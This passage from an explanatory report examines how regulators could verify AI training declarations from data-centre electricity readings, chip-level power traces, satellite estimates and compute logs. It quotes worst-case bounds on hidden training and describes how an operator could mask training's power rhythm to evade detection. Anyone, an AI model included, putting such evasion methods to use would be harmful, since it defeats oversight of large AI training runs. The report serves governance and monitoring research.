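In test calculations on an A100, the Nvidia chip before the H100, one operation took between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. Even if an inspector could confirm that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, each operation could have taken between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules. The energy varies because some numbers make more of the chip's transistors switch than others do, and multiplying zeros uses the least.

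The hidden work, β, is a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. Two limits apply to it:

- **Energy:** β ≤ h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + b
- **Capacity:** β ≤ (1 − h) × γ

Here h is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work uses. The energy used by a declared operation ranges from r_low to r_high, and a hidden operation uses at least r_hidden. The inspector's uncertainty about the chip's idle power adds b, and γ is how much faster the hidden format runs than the declared one.

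For hidden work in 8-bit numbers, r_hidden is 0.51 picojoules, b is about 0.26 and γ is 2. Declaring more work lets the operator disguise more energy use, but leaves less of the machine free for hidden work. The operator can hide the most when declared work takes up 42 percent of the machine. The energy limit is then 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, and the capacity limit is 0.58 × 2. Both come to 1.16, so the meter reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared-format capacity.

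That is a worst case that a real operator might not be able to reach. In an actual test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 percent of capacity, and the total energy used was the same as in a run with no hidden work.

An inspector could reduce the worst case to 34 percent by re-running the declared work to measure its energy use, but only if the inspector also knew the chips' clock speed, which no current method can reliably provide. Assuming that the hidden work resembled the real language-model calculations that were measured, rather than the multiplication of zeros, would reduce the worst case to about 7 percent. A narrower estimate of the chip's idle power would reduce it further, to 5.9 percent.

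Kimpson and colleagues tested only A100s and offer no bound for a whole data center. The chips at the H100 site could do about 2.2×10^27 operations a year at full speed. If the 5.9 percent figure applied there, the operator could still hide about 1.3×10^26 operations a year, enough for a training run above the 10^26 threshold each year.

### Reading the meter more often

Unlike an annual total, hourly readings could show that a site ran near its maximum load day and night for 40 days, then returned to a pattern that dipped while its users slept. That would suggest a training run and roughly when it happened. But a company can also keep the load just as flat by filling quiet hours with work that isn't urgent, such as processing a large archive.

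Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers facility metering a coarse proxy for computing. Power readings alone cannot distinguish large training runs from climate simulations and financial modelling, which also draw high power for long periods. As of April, Ansari knew of no published study that measured how often a power-based test would raise a false alarm.

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to estimate how reliably AI training can be detected from a site's power readings. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, which makes the site's power use rise and fall. A program that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases.

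The program needed at least two meter readings a second, and with only one it detected just 33 percent of runs. An hourly figure averages about 3,600 of these cycles together, so it could not show their rhythm. Two readings a second come to 63 million a year, compared with 8,760 hourly readings and one annual total.

An operator could disguise the rhythm by varying how much work the chips did in each cycle. The best version of this method hid training in 73 percent of five-minute windows, but a full day of monitoring detected 87 percent of the runs. In a small experiment, the method also nearly doubled the computing needed to train a model to the same quality.

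The method has weaknesses, though. Other repetitive work can trigger it, a large battery could smooth the load, and nobody has tested the method on a working data center.

Measurements closer to the chip are more precise. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) recorded the power draw of a single H200, a chip similar to the H100, ten million times a second, and used the recordings to distinguish training from inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy.

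Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used the chips' own sensors instead. Accuracy was about 98 percent but fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguised workloads, as Kimpson and colleagues report. The operator also controls those sensors, so an inspector would have to trust the operator not to alter the readings.

### What outsiders can already estimate

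A regulator can estimate a site's capacity without EIA's survey. Epoch AI does this by counting cooling units and their fans in satellite images, because almost all the electricity chips use becomes heat that the site has to remove. It adds up the units' estimated cooling capacity and converts the total into power for computing. It then compares the result with building and air-quality permits, company statements and, where it can, the number of chips.

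Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at a Google site in Omaha and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, which almost exactly matched a permit. Six estimates for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. It expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Some errors are much larger. Epoch AI first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling equipment to count. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, but the share could be from 30 to 79 percent.

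Other public estimates differ from it. Epoch AI finds that Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, was the first to reach one gigawatt, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth, according to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*.

A Harvard-led study covered in Fortune's *Data centers went from 3% of Oregon’s power use to 23%* (2026) used building footprints to estimate that 403 very large American data centers consume 82 terawatt-hours a year. The estimate is probably too low, because the researchers included only sites they could verify. The Virginia sites in the study accounted for about 15 percent of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, put data centers at 28 percent of its own sales there, but it serves only part of the state.

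EIA's survey would improve on these estimates because it would record how much electricity a site used, while a satellite image mostly shows how much it could use. This would improve the national statistics a lot, but it would help a regulator checking a training declaration less. The regulator could replace a power estimate that is usually within a factor of 1.4 with a good measurement, but would still have to convert electricity into operations, and that conversion could be off by much more.

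### The figures that would help most

A regulator could fairly easily resolve most of the uncertainty about cooling and hardware by asking for separate meter readings and a list of chips on a form. The number format and the share of peak speed that chips reach are harder to collect because they change from one job to the next.

A regulator would need records of individual jobs to learn how a company used its chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip type, hours used and purpose of every workload, such as research or serving customers. They argue that strong auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat.

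Two companies could have the same electricity bill but use their computing for different purposes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it divides its own computing, and includes two example disclosures. In one, a company uses 66 percent of its computing to make its models more capable. In the other, a company uses 20 percent for this and 51 percent to serve customers.

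An annual electricity total would be more useful alongside such a log than alone, because it could reveal missing entries. On the H100 site, a run of 10^26 operations would appear in the log as about 69 million chip-hours. If the year's log listed 280 million chip-hours, at 1.4 kilowatts per chip, it would account for about 390 gigawatt-hours. If the meter showed 876 gigawatt-hours, an auditor would know that more than half of the site's electricity use was missing from the log.
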